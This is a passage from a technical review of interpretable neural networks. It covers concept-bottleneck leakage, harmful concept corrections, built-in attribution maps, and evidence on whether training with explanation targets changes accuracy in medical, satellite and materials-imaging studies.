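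Such a network can easily learn to ignore its concepts, so that correcting them has almost no effect. To counter this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss. During training, the software replaces all the concept scores with their true values, leaves the unnamed numbers as they are, and penalises the network if its decision is then wrong. This encourages the decision layer to use the concepts where they help and the unnamed numbers for whatever the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies only the missing information and leaves each concept's own information where a user can change it.

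With this loss, the hybrid network responded well to corrections and predicted the concepts about as accurately as the independent bottleneck did. To compare how the two networks used the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both networks. The average was 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points, and 2.01 for a hybrid without the extra loss. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid should not count as interpretable if the independent bottleneck does.

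A list of the five largest weights can miss most of a decision. Suppose each of five concepts adds 1 to a species' score, and each of the 500 unnamed numbers adds 0.02. The concepts fill the top five places and contribute a total of 5, but the unnamed numbers contribute a total of 10. The accuracy figures also support this. If the hybrid gets many more birds right than a network restricted to the same 22 concepts, something other than those concepts must have made the difference for many birds.

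Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then explain a decision only partly, but argues that this is true of any network with an incomplete list of concepts, leaky or not. This confuses explaining the correct answer with explaining the network's own answer. Without leakage, a network with an incomplete list lacks information it needs to find the correct answer, so it will often be wrong. But the concepts still fully explain the answer it gives, because nothing else went into it. Someone who wants to know why a network made a mistake needs an explanation of the answer it gave.

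In the hospital example, a hybrid network could use the scanner mark through its unnamed numbers while still reporting every medical concept correctly and responding sensibly when a doctor corrected one. None of the measures above would reveal that it was using the mark. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the worry about shortcuts legitimate but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. It is a general problem, but people ask for explanations largely to find shortcuts, and a shortcut can go undetected when the network uses it through a path that no concept describes.

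The practical half of the argument is stronger. A hospital choosing between medical equivalents of the two bird networks may reasonably prefer the one that is right far more often and can still be corrected. It should then use the concepts to steer the network and test for shortcuts by other means.

### When true corrections make things worse

A few months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that benign leakage does not guarantee safe corrections. Even if a network comes arbitrarily close to meeting the two conditions for benign leakage, replacing its concepts with the true values can still increase its error by any amount.

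Correcting a concept can make the output wrong, because the decision layer may have learned to compensate for the network's own mistakes. Suppose the correct output equals the value of a concept, and the network scores the concept as 1 when it should be 0. If an unnamed number is −1, the decision layer adds the two and gets 0, which is right. When a user corrects the concept to 0, the unnamed number stays at −1, and the output becomes −1.

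Users rarely correct every concept, so Verghese and colleagues studied what happens when only some are corrected. They trained hybrid networks on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts increased the average error of the decision in networks trained without any special loss, but reduced it slightly in those trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss. Even with this loss, the average error rose above its starting level at least once in 91.2% of the orders.

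They then added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the decision worse. The share of correction orders that made the decision worse at some point fell to 51.4%, and the largest increase in error along the way fell by 93%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

The harm was common but small. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the largest increase in the loss averaged 0.0054, which few users would notice, though the increase may have been much larger for individual images. The result matters more for what an intervention can prove. If correcting a concept's score to its true value can worsen the decision, the decision layer is not using that score simply as a measure of the concept, even if accuracy rises after all the corrections. Harm also tended to be greater where the concepts left more of the task unexplained, which fits the idea that the decision relied more on the unnamed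 numbers in those cases.

### Networks whose map is part of the calculation

Someone has to name and label the concepts. Other researchers have tried to make the map part of the decision, so that no separate explanation is needed.

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for using interpretable models instead of black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be the network, so the original would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, and recommends models that people can follow directly.

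GP-UNet, which Dubost, Bortsova and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies a version of this idea to brain scans. Its training labels give only the number of lesions in a scan, not their positions. The network produces a map the size of the scan, and a final pooling layer reduces the map to an estimated lesion count. Removing that layer gives the map directly, without computing a gradient or adding a second head. The map also has a much higher resolution than the last feature maps of an ordinary classifier.

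FA-CNN, from *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026), does something similar for classification. It gives each class its own group of feature maps in the last layer. The score for a class is the average of the cells in its group, and the network divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get a probability. The explanation for a class is the average of its maps. Farvardin and Chapman prove that this average is the same as the Grad-CAM map, so one pass through the network produces the maps for every class.

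Suppose, for example, that the averaged map for "glioma" has four cells with values 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the map for "meningioma" has 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The scores are the means of these cells, 0.3 and 0.1, which give probabilities of 75% and 25%. The cell with value 0.8 accounts for two thirds of the glioma score. No cell can be negative, so the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM, which removes evidence against a class in other networks, changes nothing here.

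FA-CNN also restricts how the maps develop. An ordinary convolution can shuffle its feature maps at will, so the tenth map in one layer need not have anything to do with the tenth map in the next. FA-CNN computes layer L from the layer before it as

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) × X_{L−1} + (1/L) × tanh(F(X_{L−1})))

where F stands for the convolutions. The tanh function keeps their output between −1 and 1, so no layer can overwrite what came before. After a suitable rescaling, a value can change by at most 1/N per layer in a network with N layers. In a photograph of a stork, the early maps for "stork" also lit up the grass, and this faded after the ninth layer. The guarantee is modest, though. In a network of 20 layers, the map at layer 10 could still differ from the final one by half of the full range.

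These networks avoid the main weakness of a parallel head, because the displayed map determines the score. However, the map does not fully explain the score. As with Grad-CAM, it describes cells rather than pixels, so a bright cell over the tumour might still get its value from a mark elsewhere in the image. GP-UNet's finer map has the same problem, since a small cell can have a large field of view.

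FA-CNN's maps also cannot show evidence against a class. The last layer only adds up positive values, so any such evidence must have acted earlier, by keeping cells dark. A dark cell could mean that the network found nothing there or that it found evidence against the class. A class can also lose probability simply because another class's score went up, as with a softmax.

Farvardin and Chapman compared the maps with others by removing pixels, and RISE and occlusion did better than the maps. That test favours methods that also work by hiding parts of the image, but the result is consistent with the gap between cells and pixels.

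Rudin also objects that heatmaps show where a network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. This applies to built-in heatmaps too. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks much like the one for "transverse flute". A GP-UNet map can show that the network counted a lesion at a certain spot, but not whether it recognised the lesion by its shape, its brightness or a scanner artefact. A concept layer can state such a reason in words, but its score may also contain other information.

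## Whether joint training raises or lowers accuracy

Supporters of joint training hope that it makes a network more accurate as well as easier to explain. EAT gained up to 2.72 percentage points from its attributes, while One For All lost an average of 0.1 points. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds the same inconsistency across multi-task learning research.

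Even when joint training raises accuracy, training the network to explain itself may not be the cause. A jointly trained network often has more weights than the network it is compared with, and it may also have had more labels or more careful tuning. The fairest comparison keeps everything the same except the explanation target, but few studies do this.

### Why a second task can help

A second task can provide more information about each image. A diagnosis gives one label per scan, while an outline of the tumour on a 225 × 225 pixel scan gives 50,625, one for each pixel. Neighbouring pixels mostly have the same label, so the outline contains far less information than 50,625 independent labels would. But unlike the diagnosis, it shows where the tumour is, which can matter a lot when there are only a few hundred scans.

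The second task can also make the network less likely to learn noise. A large network can memorise accidental details, such as a scratch on one scan labelled "glioma". The scratch does not help outline tumours, so the outline loss does not train the shared encoder to represent it. *Federated Multi-Task Learning for Bladder Tumor Segmentation and MIBC Classification* (2026) calls this effect implicit regularisation.

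### Why it can hurt

As the earlier example of a single weight showed, the two losses can pull the encoder in different directions. For several shared weights at once, let g₁ be the gradient of the main loss and g₂ the gradient of the explanation loss. A small training step of size η changes the main loss by about

−η × (g₁ · g₁ + λ × g₁ · g₂)

*CRLoMTL* (2026) gives a negative g₁ · g₂ as a common sign of conflict. Suppose there are two shared weights, with g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−3, 2). Then g₁ · g₁ is 5 and g₁ · g₂ is −4. At λ = 1 the bracket is 5 − 4 = 1, so the main loss still falls, but only a fifth as fast as it would without the explanation loss. At λ = 2 the bracket is 5 − 8 = −3, so the main loss rises.

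This formula describes the loss on the training images. Slower progress on those images may even improve the network's accuracy on new ones if it would otherwise have memorised noise.

Some training methods alter conflicting gradients so that they interfere less. PCGrad, for example, does this by projecting them. But *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that such methods can lower performance.

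Joint training can also lower accuracy if the encoder is too small to hold the features that both tasks need, as *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) points out. Each task may then get a poor compromise. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) suggests that this happened when one network predicted both the hardness and the electrical resistivity of alloys. The paper also cites conflicting gradients as a cause, but the cosine of the angle between them was −0.0002, which is too close to zero to indicate much conflict.

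Finally, the labels for the second task may be wrong. If an outline marks the grass instead of the cow, training pushes the encoder to learn features of grass.

The similarity of two tasks' gradients may help predict whether training them together will help. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* reports a correlation of 0.71 between this similarity and the benefit of joint training. Comparing the gradients is only meaningful if the tasks share training examples. Explanation targets and main labels usually do, because they describe the same images.

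### Crop yields, land cover and trees

Najjar and colleagues avoided the cost of annotation by using data that networks for satellite images often take as extra inputs, such as crop type or elevation. They trained their network to predict these data instead, so users need only the satellite images after training.

The work on crop yields used a transformer and data from 497 fields in northern Argentina. The table gives R², the share of the variation in yield that the network explained.

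| Test pixels | Trained on that crop alone | Trained on all crops | All crops, also predicting crop type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crops | – | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Soybean | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Wheat | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Corn | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Predicting the crop type as a second task improved accuracy most for soybeans, but a network trained on soybeans alone was more accurate. The second task therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training on soybeans together with other crops.

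A network that predicted both crop type and elevation data scored only 0.75. This drop is hard to interpret because that network also received weather data as input. A network with crop type as its only extra output and one kind of extra input scored 0.77.

On the second dataset, images of land cover from across Europe, a CNN reached 87.94% accuracy without auxiliary tasks and between 87.89% and 87.93% with one to four of them. Intersection over union fell in every case, from 0.388 to between 0.373 and 0.381, although Najjar and colleagues conclude that the extra tasks neither helped nor hurt. Accuracy mostly reflects the common kinds of land cover, so the network may have become worse at identifying the rarer ones.

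On the third dataset, aerial and satellite images of trees, no auxiliary task improved the F1 score.

| Extra outputs | F1 for genus |
|---|---|
| None | 74.3 |
| Forest stand type | 74.3 |
| Stand type and age | 72.2 |
| Age | 71.8 |
| Stand type and foliage type | 71.1 |
| Stand type, foliage type and age | 70.4 |
| Foliage type | 70.3 |

Giving the network the trees' age as an input raised its score by 2.6 points to 76.9, whereas training it to predict age lowered the score by 2.5 points. An input can supply information that the images lack, but a prediction task can only direct the network towards information already in them. If age is hard to judge from above, training the network to predict it may mostly add noise.

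In the yield results, by contrast, crop type helped slightly as an output and hurt as an input. Najjar and colleagues think that predicting the crop gave the network better shared features. That is possible, but they tuned the task weights by hand and report no repeated runs, so the gain of 0.01 could easily be chance.

### When both predictions are wrong

Najjar and colleagues also argue that the auxiliary predictions help explain mistakes in the main one. In two soybean fields, the error in predicted yield was generally larger at pixels where the network had misidentified the crop, though in one field this pattern appeared only early in training. When the tree network chose the wrong genus, that genus usually still belonged to the forest stand type it had predicted.

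The link was weaker for land cover. The correlation between errors in land cover and errors in the auxiliary tasks never exceeded 0.23, so errors in an auxiliary task accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in land cover errors. Errors in land cover and elevation tended to coincide along riverbanks and the edges of terrain.

Because of such links, a farmer who knows that a field contains soybeans has reason to trust the network's yield forecast less if the network labels the crop as corn. But the network scored 99.4% on crop type, so mistaking one crop for another can directly explain the yield error at very few pixels.

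The links also don't show that one mistake caused the other, because a riverbank may be hard both to classify and to measure, even for two separate networks.

### Outlines in brain scans

The largest gain comes from a study of enlarged perivascular spaces, small fluid-filled cavities around blood vessels in the brain. Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task learning for the automatic grading of enlarged perivascular space burden*, trained CNNs to grade how many of these spaces a scan shows in each of two brain regions. They compared three networks: one that received only the scans, one that also received outlines of the spaces predicted by a separate network, and one with a second head that learned to draw the outlines.

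The table gives results for 248 test patients. Mean average precision summarises how well the network separates the grades, and higher is better.

| Network | Mean average precision | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans only | 52.1 | 48.2–58.3 | 53.2% |
| Outlines as an input | 60.2 | 55.9–66.1 | 57.1% |
| Outlines as a second output | 64.1 | 59.7–69.3 | 58.5% |

The middle row is a control in which the network received the outlines as an input. This produced 8 of the 12 points gained, so most of the benefit may come from the extra labels rather than from joint training. The other 4 points may be due to joint training, but the confidence intervals overlap. Phitidis and colleagues trained each network from three random starting points and averaged the predictions, which makes a lucky run less likely to explain the result. However, they split the patients into training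 and test sets only once.

The outlines were far from perfect. A partly automatic method had produced most of them, and counts based on them often disagreed with trained observers' grades. They still helped, perhaps because they mostly marked the right kind of structure. Joint training does not seem to have improved outlining, since the second head drew worse outlines than a dedicated network did. Its Dice score (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) was 54%, against 63% for the dedicated network, whose design was also better suited to outlining.

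Other studies lack the comparison needed to measure a gain. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, trained nine CNNs on 4,834 brain scans, each with one head to classify the tumour and another to outline it. They write that the outline strengthens the classifier, but they did not train any of the nine without the outline head. The best network classified 460 of 483 test images correctly (95%), and the same network without that head might have done just as well. They also report no repeated runs.

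Training the network to outline tumours as well as classify them did not make the classifier's attribution maps match the tumours closely. Nguezet and colleagues computed three kinds of attribution map from the classification head, and the best had an average Dice score of only 0.384 against the true outlines. Even this score is inflated, because they chose the brightness cut-off that gave the best overlap with each tumour's true outline.

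A better test adds the tasks one at a time. *Adversarial Multi-Task Learning for Liver Tumor Segmentation, Dynamic Enhancement Regression, and Classification* (2025) did this for liver tumours, using the same encoder and training settings throughout, and reported that the tasks consistently helped one another.

### Learning from another method's maps

Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, trained networks on explanations that needed no annotators. Their method has two stages:

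1. Train an ordinary CNN, then use SHAP to compute an attribution map of the correct class for each training image.
2. Freeze the part of the CNN that computes features and add a second encoder based on the same design. A decoder learns to reproduce the SHAP map from the second encoder's output, while a new classifier learns to predict the class from the outputs of both encoders.

The second-stage loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times the squared difference between the two maps. The table gives accuracy on three datasets of small photographs, before and after adding the second encoder.

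| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 68.0% → 70.7% | 36.2% → 39.5% | 52.6% → 55.9% |
| MobileNet | 94.6% → 96.3% | 76.7% → 79.4% | 91.1% → 95.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 98.1% → 98.4% | 87.9% → 89.1% | 98.8% → 99.0% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by between 0.24 and 4.72 percentage points. But the maps may not be the cause, because the new network also has an extra encoder and a further stage of training, and two encoders often do better than one. Setting λ to zero would control for the extra encoder, since it keeps that encoder but removes the maps. Apicella and colleagues tried only values of λ from 0.2 to 1.4. They also do not report repeated runs.

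The SHAP maps cannot have improved the original features, because those were frozen. If the maps helped, they did so by shaping the second encoder. They contain no outside knowledge, since they come from the first network and the training labels.

### Does the target have to be right?

Experiments with language models suggest that the benefit of an explanation loss comes only partly from what the target shows. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), models trained on explanations made of partly random words still classified better than models trained without explanations, though words drawn entirely at random from a dictionary gave little benefit. The paper suggests that the random words may act as noise that reduces overfitting.

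*VisFIS* (2022) tested random targets on networks that answer questions about images. It adds four terms to the loss, and together they did not improve performance when the targets were random. One of the terms penalises attributions outside the marked region. Giving it a random region while the other three terms had correct ones did not reduce performance, so its contribution may not depend on marking the right place.

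Talies, Breitbarth and Melching ran the most careful test of wrong targets on a CNN in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2026). The network had to find the tip of a growing crack in a metal sheet from measurements of surface movement. After 30 rounds of ordinary training, they added a loss that compared the network's map with a target, using a variant of Grad-CAM to produce the map.

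Two of the targets marked the area of high stress around the crack tip, as calculated from fracture mechanics. One had a sharp edge and the other faded out gradually. Two misleading targets marked corners of the image instead. The researchers trained ten networks with each target and ten with no target.

| Target | Dice loss (lower is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| High stress, sharp edge | 0.67 | 0.36 |
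| High stress, fading | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The stress targets lowered the Dice loss, which is one minus the Dice score, by a statistically significant amount. The misleading targets did not significantly lower it, so adding a second loss does not alone explain the improvement.

However, the stress targets may have helped for a simpler reason than physics. Talies and colleagues used the same calculated stress field for every image and positioned it with the hand-labelled crack tip. The target therefore repeats the label as a larger patch, which may be easier to learn from than the few pixels that mark the tip. A plain disc centred on the tip would have been a good control. They also picked the best point in each training run using the same images on which they report the Dice loss. This makes all the scores look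 better than they would on new images, although it treats the five groups alike.

### Targets from a general-purpose program

Targets can also be wrong by accident. Hong and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that poor targets lower accuracy. They first took classifiers they had already trained and blurred everything outside a mask. All five were more accurate with masks from ALIGN's masker than with masks from SAM, the general-purpose outlining program. But this test didn't train the classifiers on the masks, so it doesn't show that training on poor masks lowers accuracy. If SAM's mask leaves out the dog, the test blurs the dog, and any classifier will have trouble recognizing it.

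The more relevant evidence comes from training ALIGN's classifier with different targets on four datasets of everyday photographs and four of wildlife. The accuracies below are averages over all eight.

| Target | Average accuracy | Collections on which it beat no target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | – |
| SAM's outlines | 82.1% | 2 of 8 |
| Brightness of each pixel | 82.4% | 4 of 8 |
| ALIGN's masker | 84.2% | 6 of 8 |

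Hong and colleagues write that training with either SAM's outlines or pixel brightness as a target gave better results than training without one. With SAM's outlines, accuracy mostly did not improve, although AUC rose on half of the collections. Pixel brightness explains nothing about what an image shows, yet it was a better target than SAM's outlines on six of the eight collections, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The paper reports no repeated runs to check this.

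The masker raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average, but its effect varied widely between collections. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points at one wildlife location and fell by 2.4 at another.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

All these gains were on test data similar to the training data, where a shortcut still works. An explanation loss that stopped a network from using a shortcut could lower its accuracy on such data and improve it only under distribution shift. For example, training with radiologists' boxes barely changed accuracy on familiar chest X-rays, but when Viviano, Simpson and colleagues reversed the shortcut, one of the methods they tested raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68.

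Under shift, ALIGN was modestly more accurate than an ordinary ResNet, averaging 65.9% compared with 64.6% over the 12 pairings of training and test collections. On familiar images from the same four collections, the average difference was 0.7 points.

ALIGN's loss also has a regularisation term, so comparing it with an ordinary ResNet does not isolate the effect of the target. DRE, an earlier method that Hong and colleagues also tested, may be a better comparison. DRE's scores on familiar images are identical to those of ALIGN without a target, which suggests that the two are the same network. DRE averaged 64.2% under shift, so the masker's target may have added 1.7 points.

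The effect can be unpredictable, as the crack-tip networks show. Talies and colleagues applied them to two more experiments with different specimens and loads. These images had no labels, so the researchers counted how often a network marked exactly one connected patch, as it should if there is one crack tip. In the experiment closer to the training data, every group did so in 97% or 98% of images. In the other, the rate was 86% without a target, 94% with the sharp-edged stress target and 67% with the fading one.

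The two stress targets came from the same physics and had worked equally well on familiar data. Results from the networks trained with the fading target also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the ten runs. Because a single patch in the wrong place counts as a success, even the 94% does not establish that those networks found the crack tip.
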